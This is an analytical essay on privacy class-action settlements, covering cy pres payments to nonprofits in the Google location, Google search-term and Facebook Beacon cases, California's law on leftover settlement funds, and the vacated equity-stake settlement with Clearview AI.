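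Every claims process costs money, so cost can justify cy pres only if it would make paying class members ineffective. The Ninth Circuit had approved a cy pres-only settlement because of cost alone only once, in a case where sending out tiny payments would have cost more than the class stood to receive. In the location case, a claims process would have left more than $30 million for claimants even at the highest cost estimate.

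Forrest pointed out that the court had never said how small a payment is too small to distribute, and asked whether the limit was five cents, a dollar or five dollars. The objectors in *Lane* had conceded that direct payments were infeasible, so the judges had no reason to examine the question. Settlements in large class actions routinely average only a small amount per class member, and administrators still pay the people who file claims.

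The table converts her estimate of what was left for claimants into individual payments. It subtracts the estimated cost of handling claims from the $42.64 million that went to the nonprofits, and assumes that every claim is valid.

| Claims rate | Claimants | Cost of handling claims | Left for claimants | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.48 million | $1.9 million | $40.74 million | $16.45 |
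| 3% | 7.43 million | $4.0 million | $38.64 million | $5.20 |
| 7% | 17.34 million | $8.2 million | $34.44 million | $1.99 |

The lowest rate is the most realistic. In the Thomson Reuters case, which also relied on advertising, about 0.3% of the class was paid. The class's lawyers cited a 22% claims rate in a Facebook settlement over face recognition. If handling each claim still cost about 47 cents, as in the 7% estimate, a 22% rate would use up about $26 million and leave each claimant about 30 cents. The majority would then be right about cost. But as Hamilton Lincoln Law Center replied, Facebook users received direct notices and an offer of more than $300 each. Nobody in the location case could have expected a similar claims rate.

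The 25-cent figure assumes that all 247.7 million people claim, which would never happen. Clifton's point about the rest of the class is stronger. At a claims rate of 1%, the choice is between $16 for one victim in a hundred and a nonprofit's privacy work for all of them. Which is better depends on what nonprofits achieve with such money, which the next section covers. Forrest answered that judges shouldn't "get to decide that they know better" if direct payment is possible.

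### The search-term case

Davila had recently handled another case against Google, with a class almost as large, in which the money did go to claimants. Users sued in 2010, alleging that when they clicked on a search result, Google passed their search terms to the website they visited, in a piece of data called a referrer header.

The original $8.5 million settlement gave class members no money. Six nonprofits would have received most of it. Davila approved the deal in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it two years later. The class was then estimated at 129 million people, so an equal share would have been less than seven cents.

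Two of the objectors, the lawyers Theodore Frank and Melissa Holyoak, took the case to the Supreme Court. The justices agreed to decide whether a settlement that pays only nonprofits can be fair to the class, but in *Frank v. Gaos* (2019) they left that question open. They vacated the settlement's approval because the lower courts had not properly examined whether the plaintiffs had standing, which requires a real injury and not just a technical violation of a statute. According to Daily Journal, Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He would have decided the question and rejected the settlement because payments to nonprofits gave the absent class members no relief.

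Davila then found that the plaintiffs did have standing, and the parties negotiated again. Under the settlement described in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023), Google paid $23 million into a common fund for people who filed claims. Nonprofits could get only a remainder too small to be worth distributing to them. Advertising reached an estimated 83% of the class, now put at 193 million people, and 2,564,682 claims came in, a rate of 1.3%.

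The lawyers estimated that each claimant would get $7.16. This was probably too high unless they expected the administrator to reject some claims. The fees and awards in the order left about $16.4 million, or $6.39 per claim filed, before administration costs.

| Settlement | Class | Fund | Fund per class member | Intended recipients after fees and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms, approved 2015 and later vacated | 129 million | $8.5 million | 7 cents | Six nonprofits |
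| Street View, upheld 2021 | 60 million | $13 million | 22 cents | Nine nonprofits |
| Search terms, approved 2023 | 193 million | $23 million | 12 cents | Claimants |
| Location history, approved 2024 | 247.7 million | $62 million | 25 cents | 21 nonprofits |

The second search-term settlement is good evidence that a claims process can work for a class of this size. Davila approved it, with a fund of only 12 cents per person, less than seven months before he found 25 cents per person too little to distribute in the location case. The two decisions may be consistent, because a judge reviews the deal the parties present and does not design a better one. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that a low average per class member rules out direct payment.

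The comparison has limits. Almost anyone who used Google in those years belonged to the search-term class, while location claimants also had to have had a particular setting switched off. The 2.56 million figure is for claims received, in a year when fraudulent claims were rising sharply, so the number of real victims may be much lower. Even if every claim was genuine, nearly 99% of the class got nothing.

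It is much less certain that the collapse of the nonprofits-only deal caused the fund to grow from $8.5 million to $23 million. The Supreme Court had not ruled against cy pres. Between the two settlements, the plaintiffs fixed state-law claims that Davila had dismissed, which gave Google more to lose. The estimated class size also grew by half, and a magistrate judge proposed the final terms. Davila called it "arguable" whether the objectors' appeals had caused the increase, but he was sure that without them the old settlement would have stood and the class would have received nothing. He awarded the objectors' lawyers $793,500.

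Users accused Google of bypassing the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser, and in 2019 another federal appeals court vacated a nonprofits-only (cy pres) settlement of their claims. Law360's *Google Beats Cert. Bid Over User Tracking In Safari Browser* reports that in August 2026 a federal court in Delaware refused to let the case proceed as a class action. Google had destroyed certain encryption keys, and the plaintiffs could not show that the keys would have reliably identified the class. Unless that ruling is reversed, most of those users will probably get neither money nor a nonprofit working on their behalf.

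Rejecting a cy pres deal is therefore risky for victims. The search-term class ended up with more money, but the Safari class has so far received none, and two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common.

### Does the money belong to the victims?

The simplest objection to cy pres is that the settlement money belongs to the people whose claims produced it. Forrest argued that nobody would consider a single plaintiff compensated if the court gave that person's damages to charity, and that the same should hold for a plaintiff who is one of millions. Hamilton Lincoln Law Center cites appeals courts elsewhere in the country that share this view. In a 2004 opinion for one of those courts, Judge Richard Posner wrote that the class gets no indirect benefit when the defendant gives the money to someone else.

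The class's lawyers, Lieff Cabraser and Ahdoot & Wolfson, took the opposite position in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024), maintaining that payments to nonprofits do compensate the class. Clifton agreed, and the Ninth Circuit has said so repeatedly. This stretches the ordinary meaning of compensation, since a person whose movements Google recorded in 2016 is no better off because a university hosts a privacy researcher in 2027. Deterrence is the stronger defense of cy pres. Posner acknowledged in the same opinion that it is used to stop a defendant from "walking away from the litigation scot-free" when the class cannot be paid.

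A claims process also gives claimants money that belongs to other victims. If 1% of the location class had claimed, each claimant would have received $16.45, of which about 17 cents would have been their own share. The rest would have come from the shares of 99 people who did not claim. The victims' ownership of the money is therefore a good reason to try to reach them, but it doesn't determine who should get the shares of those who can't be reached.

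Forrest answered that claimants are at least victims and would not be overpaid, because a loss of privacy has no fixed dollar value. This argument is persuasive for location tracking, where nobody can say that $16 is too much, but it would be less persuasive if an AI pricing tool had overcharged each customer by exactly $2. The Ninth Circuit recognized this difference in a case where claimants had already received the fixed sums they were owed. It let the leftover money go to nonprofits instead of paying claimants more than their loss or sending everyone else less than $3 each.

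The objectors also did not want their money to support causes they opposed. Some of the nonprofits work on abortion rights and racial justice, and even a grant limited to privacy can free up other funds for that work. Clifton replied that no recipient could please 247.7 million people. He was right, but that is also a reason to pay class members cash, which they can spend without agreeing on a recipient.

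### Fees and ties to the nonprofits

Critics also suspect that cy pres makes it easier for lawyers to put their own interests ahead of their clients'. The fee in the location case was a percentage of the fund, so the class's lawyers would have earned the same $18.6 million whether the rest went to victims or to nonprofits. A claims process would have meant more work for them and might have produced embarrassing results. Hamilton Lincoln Law Center adds that paying nonprofits also benefits the defendant, because fewer customers learn about the alleged wrongdoing when nobody gets a check.

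The choice of nonprofits also raises suspicions. By the objectors' count, at least six lawyers and Google employees had served on recipients' boards, and lawyers on both sides had worked with the ACLU. Some had studied at the universities that received money. Google had already donated to at least seven of the recipients.

Other evidence suggested that the two sides had not colluded. The case had involved two rounds of motions to dismiss, about 26 months of disputes over documents and other evidence, and three days of mediation. According to the settlement agreement, the parties did not discuss fees while negotiating its main terms. Google kept the right to challenge the lawyers' fee request but did not use it. Davila found no substantial doubt that the nonprofits had been chosen on merit. Both sides promised not to influence how the nonprofits spent the money, and Google promised that the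 grants would be in addition to its usual donations.

That last promise matters for deterrence because if a grant replaces a donation that Google would have made anyway, the settlement costs the company less than $62 million. Nobody can fully check whether a grant has done so, because nobody knows what Google would otherwise have given.

There is an obvious conflict of interest here, and disclosing it does not remove it, though none of this proves collusion. In the earlier search-term appeal, Judge Clifford Wallace proposed requiring lawyers with ties to a recipient to show under oath that those ties played no role and that they had seriously considered other institutions. This safeguard would take little effort, but it would not correct the incentive created by a percentage fee, which also exists in claims processes. Basing part of the fee on the money that reaches victims would address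 that incentive more directly.

### Judges as grant-makers

The last major objection was that Davila had exceeded a court's proper role by becoming the administrator of a $42 million grant program. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal judges to deciding disputes. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Center, Davila moved nearly $5 million from some nonprofits to others. He doubled the proposed grant to the National Cybersecurity Alliance, partly because he liked its outreach to women. He gave Free Press, an advocacy group, an extra $500,000 for sending someone to the hearing. He will also receive the nonprofits' reports.

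Such discretion can create conflicts of interest for judges as well. When Google settled a case over its social network Buzz, the judge added to the list of recipients a center at a university where he taught.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether any of this exceeds a judge's powers, because the objectors had not raised the constitutional argument in Davila's court. Clifton noted that accepting it would "significantly disrupt accepted legal doctrine and practice". Forrest agreed that it came too late but thought it deserved a proper hearing in another case. Clifton, writing for the majority, said Davila did not have to find ideal recipients and quoted an earlier ruling that this would intrude on the parties' private negotiations, yet Davila had already rewritten the amounts they had negotiated. Limiting judges to approving or rejecting a proposed list would give them less room for favoritism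 but give the lawyers more.

The Supreme Court may eventually settle these questions. In 2013, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court might need to clarify when judges can use cy pres and how they should choose the recipients. The location case would let the justices take up the issue they avoided in *Frank v. Gaos*. The objectors told the Ninth Circuit they were willing to seek a rehearing before a larger panel, but no request had been reported by early December 2026. The normal deadline for a petition to the Supreme Court was November 24, 90 days after the decision, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

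## Facebook's Beacon foundation and California's leftover funds: what the nonprofits did

The Ninth Circuit approved the Google location settlement partly because it expected the nonprofits' privacy work to help 247.7 million people who would get no money. Two older programs left enough records to examine whether such work helps anyone. One is a foundation created to settle a privacy case against Facebook, and the other is a California law that sends leftover settlement money to nonprofits. Neither involves AI, but an AI settlement paid to nonprofits would work in much the same way.

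### The Beacon settlement

In November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which published what its users did on other companies' websites, such as those of the film rental chain Blockbuster and the ticket seller Fandango. Users sued in *Lane v. Facebook*, alleging that they had not had enough notice or choice. Facebook agreed to shut Beacon down and pay $9.5 million. According to *Court Approves $9.5 Million Settlement* (2013), a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Beacon had affected about 3.6 million users, and $2.3 million went to the lawyers. Most of the rest went to a new nonprofit, the Digital Trust Foundation.

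The consumer group Public Citizen and some Facebook users asked the trial judge to reject the deal. Computerwoche's *Judge approves Facebook's settlement offer in Beacon case* reports their complaint that Facebook would help write the foundation's mission and bylaws and appoint its board. They also pointed out that Facebook had already discontinued Beacon voluntarily. The judge approved the deal anyway. Six Ninth Circuit judges dissented when their colleagues let it stand. Chief Justice Roberts made his 2013 remarks on cy pres when the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

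The foundation had three unpaid directors: Chris Hoofnagle, who headed a law and technology center at Berkeley; Larry Magid, who ran the internet safety group ConnectSafely; and Erin Egan, a Facebook executive. Magid said the board reviewed and chose research proposals itself, so Egan helped decide how to spend money that her employer had paid.

The Digital Trust Foundation had $6,760,146 in assets at the start of 2014, according to Siviq's copy of its tax return for that year, titled *Digital Trust Foundation*. Later returns on the same site show how it spent the money.

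| Year | Grants | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0 | $127,918 |
| 2015 | $3,068,475 | $101,508 |
| 2016 | $1,768,470 | $55,253 |
| 2017 | $1,139,244 | $9,598 |
| 2018 | $367,677 | $17,207 |
| 2019 | $84,321 | $20,475 |
| Total | $6,428,187 | $331,959 |

About 95% of the money went out as grants, so the foundation was cheap to run. The first grants came more than seven years after Beacon's launch, mainly because the appeals delayed them.

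### What the foundation bought

The directors had finished choosing recipients by June 2015. The Digital Trust Foundation listed four funding areas: privacy education for young people, the online privacy of people with low incomes and little education, digital abuse such as cyberstalking, and general support for groups working on privacy and security. YTH, a grantee, had earlier named a fifth area, new privacy-enhancing technology, which was not on the final list.

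The foundation announced $1.6 million for work on digital abuse, including a national survey, an online platform for victims and three projects on how the law protects them. Another $1.4 million went to five research groups studying privacy among poorer Americans. New America (2015) reported that the largest of these grants was more than $700,000, for a three-year study with community organizations in three cities. Impala's *DT Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax data, puts total grants to New America at about $1 million and to Data & Society, another research institute, at $971,400. Together the two received about 30% of all the grant money. Smaller grants funded projects such as a youth privacy campaign at California State University, Northridge, which received $193,491, according to CSUN's *Kristen Walker and Tina Kiesler, Digital Trust Foundation*.

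The University of New Hampshire's *Digital Trust Foundation* page lists two more grants, one for four studies of cyberbullying and one for a paper on how to write privacy messages. The foundation's 2018 tax return, posted on Siviq, includes three negative grant entries totaling $163,750, for a journalism center, an education company and a county education department. The return gives no reason for them, but most likely the grantees returned money or the foundation canceled grants it had already recorded.

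No public evaluation of the grants appears to exist, so it is impossible to say whether the $6.4 million made anyone's data safer. The foundation's instructions to applicants required an evaluation plan under only two of its funding strategies. Its tax returns describe each grant's purpose in a phrase and don't report results. The final return on Siviq records that the organization "completed it's purpose", distributed what was left and closed.

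Many of the grants were not aimed at the people whose claims had funded them. Beacon's victims were Facebook users whose purchases and rentals appeared on the site without their agreement. About a quarter of the grant money went to addressing digital abuse, which is usually committed by a classmate or former partner rather than a company sharing data. The youth programs fit even less well, because most people who were teenagers in 2015 had been too young for a Facebook account while Beacon was running. Helping them was worthwhile, but it is hard to call it compensation for the class.

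These records contain no evidence that Egan steered money away from Facebook's critics. In 2018 the foundation paid $25,000 each to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Digital Democracy, both of which campaign against the data practices of large technology companies. But the foundation also funded research on poor people's privacy and lessons for teenagers, which Facebook could comfortably support, and a list of grants cannot show which proposals a more independent board would have chosen.

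Some cy pres money goes through an established grant-maker instead, which avoids giving the defendant a seat on the board. The Rose Foundation (2016), a California charity, held an open competition for money from a privacy settlement with Netflix and awarded more than $400,000 in December 2015. This is a better way to choose recipients, but it doesn't by itself show what they achieved.

### California's law on leftover money

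Since 1993, a California statute has governed leftover money from class actions in state court. When class members do not collect everything a judgment entitles them to, the judge must order the defendant to pay the remainder, with interest, to nonprofits, so the money cannot revert to the defendant. The statute does not apply to cases against public bodies. The money can support projects that benefit the class or people in a similar position, or that promote the law behind the case. It can also fund child advocacy or free legal help for the poor, whatever the case was about.

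The state has tried twice to track this money. The original law required reports to the State Bar, but courts did not comply, and the legislature dropped the requirement in 2001. In 2018 it ordered courts to send copies of their judgments to the Judicial Council, which runs the state's court system, so that the California Research Bureau could publish a summary every five years. Lawyers must also tell the judge about any connection to a recipient that could look improper.

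Stam (2024) produced the first of these summaries in *Class Action Residual Disbursements to Nonprofits*. The bureau had received 210 documents covering 2019 to 2023, none of which contained everything the law required. Of the 210, 14 were duplicates and 37 had expired and would no longer open.

| Required information | Documents containing it |
|---|---|
| Name of the case | 142 |
| Name of the judge | 135 |
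| Name of the recipient | 128 |
| Amount paid to a nonprofit | 108 |
| What the case was about | 44 |
| How the nonprofit plans to use the money, if known | 5 |
| Purpose of the payment | 0 |

The recorded payments totaled $12,583,836 over five years, and more than 100 nonprofits received money. The Youth Law Center received the most, about $2.07 million, followed by Bay Area Legal Aid ($1.31 million), Legal Aid at Work ($1.19 million) and Habitat for Humanity Orange County ($1.04 million). The real total is probably higher. The 37 expired files would add about $3 million if they held as much per document as the readable ones, and nobody knows how many judgments the courts never sent. Even so, the recorded $2.5 million a year is small for a state of about 40 million people. The Google location settlement alone gave nonprofits more than three times that five-year total.

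The missing purposes are a bigger problem than the missing dollar amounts. Habitat for Humanity builds homes, so a $1 million payment to it would make sense after a case about bad mortgages or unsafe housing, but much less sense after one about unpaid overtime. Only 44 documents described the case and none explained the payment, so an outsider often cannot check even how the money relates to the class. Results are harder still to check, because the statute calls for a nonprofit's plans for the money but not for a report on how it was used.

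A standard form would fix much of this. The bureau's staff spent an average of 20 minutes on each document, searching through judgments and orders that each court laid out differently. Stam recommends standardizing the submissions. The federal court in northern California already has such a form for payouts, but it records how much nonprofits were paid, not what the money achieved.

### Cy pres and lawyers' fees

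Discussions of how cy pres affects lawyers' fees usually start with two law review articles. In *Cy Pres Relief and the Pathologies of the Modern Class Action* (2010), Martin Redish, Peter Julian and Samantha Zyontz found that federal courts approved cy pres awards several times as often after 2000 as before. They argued that money for charity makes a settlement look larger, which helps justify a larger fee. In *Cy Pres in Class Action Settlements* (2014), Rhonda Wasserman argued that percentage fees give lawyers little reason to look for more victims. She proposed that judges normally reduce the fee when money goes to nonprofits, and that they appoint someone to argue against the payment.

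The cases discussed here fit Wasserman's account. The lawyers received 24% of the Beacon fund and 30% of the Google location fund, while ordinary class members received nothing in either case. In a 2026 settlement over children's data, where the money goes to claimants, the lawyers said they would ask for up to 30%. The lawyers' share of the fund was thus no higher when nonprofits got the money, but their fees were far higher relative to what victims received.

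A handful of cases cannot show whether cy pres also raises fees in dollars, as Redish and his co-authors feared. Testing this would require comparing similar cases with and without cy pres, and California's records are much too incomplete for that.

### How judges checked recipients in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent refusal involved about $63 million that the US government owed to 1,137 Vietnam veterans who had become ill after exposure to the herbicide Agent Orange and had since died. Private investigators had failed to find some of the survivors, and many of the veterans had no eligible survivors or open estate, so the class's lawyers proposed giving the money to a nonprofit. *California Federal Court Rejects Cy Pres Distribution In Massive Class Action* (Maatman, Anderson and Perry, 2025) reports that Judge William Alsup refused because neither the 1991 settlement nor any statute allowed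 such a payment. He told the lawyers to search again, place advertisements and try to pay the estates even if that was costly.

The veterans were owed about $55,000 each on average, enough to justify an expensive search, unlike a share of 25 cents. Maatman and his colleagues, who defend companies against class actions, add that courts are scrutinizing cy pres more closely even where a settlement provides for it. The Google location decision a year later suggests the opposite, at least for settlements with tiny average shares.

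In privacy cases where claimants are paid first, cy pres can be a very small part of the settlement. Mealey's *122K Cy Pres Award Approved In $27.5M Thomson Reuters Data-Selling Settlement* (2026) reports that a judge sent the last $122,101.51, about 0.4% of the fund, to a consumer nonprofit after finding its work closely enough connected to the privacy claims.

Judge Casey Pitts asked about recipients at an earlier stage in the children's data case, in which families accused Google of collecting data through children's apps to target advertising. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that he ordered an extra brief on why the proposed nonprofits were suitable, although the $8.25 million fund goes first to children who file claims. The lawyers answered that the groups advocate for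 rules and policies that protect children. Pitts gave preliminary approval on May 1 and set the final hearing for September 24.

This fund is between $0.83 and $2.17 per class member, depending on how many children were affected. The Beacon fund was larger per person, at about $2.64 per affected user, yet most of what was left after the lawyers' fees went to a foundation. The lawyers in the children's case expect 1% to 2% of the class to claim and forecast payments of $40 to $200 each, but they seem to have divided the entire fund. After the maximum fees and the estimated costs, about $5.3 million would be left, enough for payments of roughly $27 to $140.

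Pitts and the judge in the Thomson Reuters case both checked whether a nonprofit's mission matched the case. That check would have caught a payment to an unrelated charity, but a nonprofit can pass it every time without showing that its earlier awards helped anyone.

### What would count as a benefit to victims

Nonprofits that receive cy pres money usually describe their activities. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) lists awards from more than a dozen cases, including Beacon, Street View and the Dish sales calls. It spends the money on reports, educational material, advice to lawmakers, complaints to regulators and briefs in other people's lawsuits. The Dish award also helped it set up a project on telephone privacy. EPIC accepts no corporate donations, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that critics worry about. But its account includes no measure of results,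 such as whether anyone received fewer unwanted calls.

Three nonprofits defended cy pres before the Supreme Court in *Frank v. Gaos*. Their brief, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Frank v Gaos Amicus CDT EFF NCL* (2018), argued that pooling the money ensures a benefit to class members. One of the three, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, received Beacon money the same year. Its interest is a good reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

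The evidence needed would depend on the kind of work. For a privacy course, a nonprofit could report how many people changed their settings or avoided a scam, compared with similar people who had not taken it. An advocacy group would have to name a law or company practice that changed and give some evidence that its work contributed. Research is harder to credit because a published study helps victims only if somebody acts on it. In every case, the nonprofit would also have to show that class members were among those who benefited and that the work would not have happened without the grant.

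The Beacon foundation's grants came to about $1.79 for each affected user. As a rough benchmark, the grants would have had to do each user at least that much good to match a cash payment of the same amount, assuming the payment cost nothing to send. Even a single change in how Facebook shared data might have been worth that much, so cy pres could well be the better use of very small sums.

Reporting on outcomes is also feasible. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) reviews the social, legal and policy effects of more than 100 grants for lawsuits in Europe over six years. The fund was assessing its own grants, and its money is not presented as cy pres. No similar review exists for Beacon or for California's leftover funds. The 21 nonprofits in the Google location settlement must already report their spending to Judge Davila every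 six months, and he could ask them to report results as well.

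## Clearview AI: a stake in the company instead of cash

Google and Facebook could easily afford their settlements, so the argument in those cases was about who should get the money. Clearview AI, a New York start-up that sells face recognition, had copied online photographs of much of the American public and could not have paid a large judgment. In 2024 it agreed to a settlement that would pay its victims based on the company's future value. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, for a reason mostly unrelated to the form of payment.

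### A database of faces without names

Clearview's software copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to convert each face into a "facial vector", a numerical description of its shape. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back the other pictures of that person in the database, with links to the websites they came from. Judge David Hamilton, writing for the Seventh Circuit appeals court in Chicago, observed in 2026 that a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships and political or religious ties.

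Clearview's database held about three billion images in early 2020. By October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The head of the Dutch data protection authority, quoted by Fortune (2024), warned that anyone with a photo on the internet could end up in the database. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

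Lawsuits followed a *New York Times* report on Clearview in January 2020, and a federal court in Chicago combined eleven of them. The class came to include everyone whose face was in the company's database and who had lived in the United States between July 2017 and June 2024. *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2025), Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman's order approving the settlement, explains that nobody could notify them individually because Clearview did not know who they were. Its customers can identify one face at a time, but the company has no list of names. Clearview could check whether a claimant is in the database by searching for their face, but the claimant would have to give the company another photograph.

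The administrator, Epiq, therefore advertised. It estimated that the notices reached 70% of American adults and would produce 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims. Nobody has counted the class, but if it has 200 million members, those claims would cover 0.03% to 0.06% of them, well below the 0.3% in the Thomson Reuters case. Coleman treated the expected number of claims as the expected size of the class. That understates how many people the settlement affected, since it would have ended the claims of everyone in the database except the 1,008 who opted out.

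### Why a victory in court might have paid nothing

The strongest claims came from Illinois. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. Victims can claim statutory damages without proving an actual loss. The law sets these at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. At the lower rate, a million Illinois residents could claim $1 billion, more than four times Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024.

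Clearview had much less than that in cash. It depended on investors and government contracts, both of which had dried up during the lawsuit. Wayne Andersen, the retired federal judge who mediated the talks, doubted that the company could survive until the end of a trial. Some of its lenders held a security interest in its technology, its main asset. In a bankruptcy, they would have had first claim on the proceeds from that technology, and the class would have shared whatever remained with the other unsecured creditors.

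Insolvency also weakens deterrence. Margaret Schaack points out in *Injury Equity* (2025) that lawyers whose fee is a share of the recovery have little reason to sue a start-up without cash, however bad its conduct. Such a company can take risks with other people's privacy and face almost no legal liability.

### How the stake would have worked

Talks in 2022 failed because the plaintiffs wanted a substantial payment. When the two sides met again in 2023, they agreed from the start that the class would need a stake in the company. They spent more than six months negotiating its size. Too large a stake might have deterred the new investors Clearview needed.

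They settled on a payment equal to the value of 23% of Clearview's shares as of September 2023, or $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. The class would have had no vote in the company. A retired magistrate judge, Sidney Schenkier, would have looked after its interests as settlement master, with the right to inspect the books and question the managers twice a year. The class could have been paid in four ways:

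- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
- Clearview merges with another company or sells itself or nearly all its assets.
- Schenkier sells the class's right to payment to an outside buyer.
- Schenkier gives up the stake and demands 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. He would have had to do this by September 30, 2027.

Only the revenue option did not depend on a buyer or a stock market. But for it to yield $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue over two and a half years, or roughly $120 million a year. Coleman never examined the revenue figures, an omission Judge Hamilton called a "significant concern".

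The stake could also shrink. The settlement gave the class only the same protection from dilution as Clearview's founders. If new investors bought a fifth of the company, the class's 23% would become 18.4%, though the company would have more money. Schaack warns that investors in start-ups often demand to be repaid before the founders receive anything. If they put in $50 million on those terms and Clearview later sold for $60 million, the founders, the class and other ordinary shareholders would divide only $10 million.

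Coleman considered 23% large compared with the settlements that Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap had reached over the same Illinois law, each for less than 1% of the company's value. The comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because those companies paid cash, while Clearview could put off paying and might never have paid much. Schaack compares the delay to a line of credit. Still, a claim on the company's value reduces what its founders and investors can earn from a sale, so it could deter them in a way that an uncollectable judgment would not.

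The lawyers were to receive 39.1% of whatever the class got, well above the 30% in the Google location case. But they shared the risk, since they would have earned nothing until the class was paid.

### What the Seventh Circuit accepted

Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with the help of Public Citizen, objecting that the payment was uncertain. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges pressed the objectors' lawyer to name a fair alternative, given the risk of bankruptcy, as Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*.

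Judge Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with an equity stake. Its value could rise as well as fall, and the alternative was "a substantial risk of bankruptcy", not a guaranteed payment. He added that Schenkier would probably have had a duty to demand the revenue payment before the deadline if no better option had appeared.

The same court had approved a similar arrangement in 2002. About 58,000 people owned land along railroad tracks where a company planned to lay fiber-optic cable, and they received full ownership of a new telecommunications company. Schaack notes that the new company started with its own assets. In a 1989 settlement, investors in a company called TSO received $2.1 million in its stock, $750,000 in cash and a promise to make up the difference if the share price stayed below $12. A company that can't afford a trial can't credibly promise that, so the victims of a poor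 start-up are likely to get the riskiest kind of equity.

### Should victims profit from the conduct they complained of?

Weissman and Claypool also argued that the settlement tied the victims' payment to the "continuation and expansion of the invasion of privacy", since victims would receive more if more police forces bought searches of their faces. Another class member, identified in the order as Lee, wrote that she wanted the behavior to stop and didn't care if Clearview went bankrupt.

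Schaack sees a case for linking the payment to the company's growth. Every new customer may invade the victims' privacy again, so a payment that grows with the company roughly tracks the total harm, which a fixed sum agreed in 2024 could not do. But the shares do not reflect how much each person was harmed. Someone the police wrongly arrested after a false match would get the same share as a neighbor whose face nobody had ever searched for.

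The closest precedent is the 1998 agreement between the large tobacco companies and 46 American states. The companies' annual payments depend partly on cigarette sales, so the states receive more money when people smoke more. But the agreement also restricted advertising to young people, and the companies raised prices to cover the payments, which helped reduce smoking. The Clearview settlement placed no new limits on the business, and a claim on the company's value would not make each search more expensive.

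Judge Hamilton answered that the objection is only as strong as the underlying legal claims. The objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and he thought legislatures should decide whether the business was acceptable. The settlement also appeared to leave people free to sue under future laws. This answer is legally sound, but it doesn't help someone like Lee, who would lose her existing claims and get only a share in the business she opposes.

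For such people, Schaack proposed a market in which class members could sell their shares of the settlement to one another. Those with "low risk tolerance or moral queasiness" could take cash at once, and others could bet on Clearview's growth. Hamilton called the idea "intriguing" in a footnote. The market would let individuals break their tie to the company, but the class as a whole would own the same stake, and Clearview would have no added reason to change. Sellers would also have trouble setting a price, because Clearview's accounts are confidential. Schaack also argued that Coleman should have rejected the deal unless it included better protection against dilution, and that courts should generally insist on limits to a defendant's future conduct.

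### The ACLU settlement and the missing injunction

The ACLU had already won such limits. It sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020 to change the company's conduct, and settled two years later. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to the database, except as BIPA allows. It also agreed not to serve Illinois state and local agencies for five years, and to let Illinois residents block their photographs from search results.

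This design needed neither a list of victims nor a rich defendant, and it protected people who had never heard of Clearview from searches by stores and strangers. Its effect on the company is harder to judge. According to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL, George Washington University's database of AI lawsuits, Clearview had already closed its non-government accounts in an attempt to avoid the Illinois court, so the settlement partly made permanent a change the company had already made. It also let most police forces keep using the database, and by June 2024 their searches had doubled within a year to two million.

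The ACLU settlement made it harder to win further limits on Clearview in the class action. Coleman reasoned that more restrictions under Illinois law would add almost nothing. Judge Hamilton agreed that the class could settle without an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. BIPA could not support a nationwide order. People outside the four states with their own claims relied mainly on unjust enrichment, the argument that Clearview should not keep profits made from their faces, and the usual remedy for that is money. Clearview was also unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, and a trial might have used up its assets.

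Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a group of states made a more modest request, that every class member at least be able to opt out of the database. This seems a reasonable minimum, since Clearview already offered an opt-out in Illinois and had extended it to California and Virginia after those states passed privacy laws. But it would probably reach few people. Like a claim form, an opt-out helps only those who know about it, and the Illinois version requires them to upload a photograph.

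### Ten shares, five shares or one

The settlement failed because of how it divided the money. The amount each claimant received would have depended on where that person had lived.

| Group | Main basis for the claim | Damages fixed by statute | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Collecting face scans without consent | $1,000 or $5,000 | 10 |
| California | Commercial use of a person's likeness | Up to $750 | 5 |
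| New York | Use of a person's picture without consent | None | 5 |
| Virginia | Use of a person's picture, computer trespass | None | 5 |
| Everyone else | Unjust enrichment | None | 1 |

All the groups drew on the same fund, so a larger share for one left less for the others. Suppose one claimant from Illinois and ten from Texas split the fund. If the Illinois claimant received ten shares for each Texan's one, the Illinois claimant would get half the money and each Texan would get 5%. At five shares to one, the Illinois claimant would get a third and each Texan 6.7%.

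Every named plaintiff who approved the division came from one of the four favored states. They also belonged to the nationwide class, but they were not suitable representatives for the Texans, because a person with ten shares gains from keeping the ratio high. No lawyer represented only the people with one share. Judge Hamilton accepted that Illinois residents probably had the strongest claims and that equal shares would have been unfair to them, and he did not call the ratio unfair. But nobody had explained how the parties arrived at ten, five and one, and without independent negotiation the court could not tell whether the numbers were reasonable. It therefore vacated Coleman's approval.

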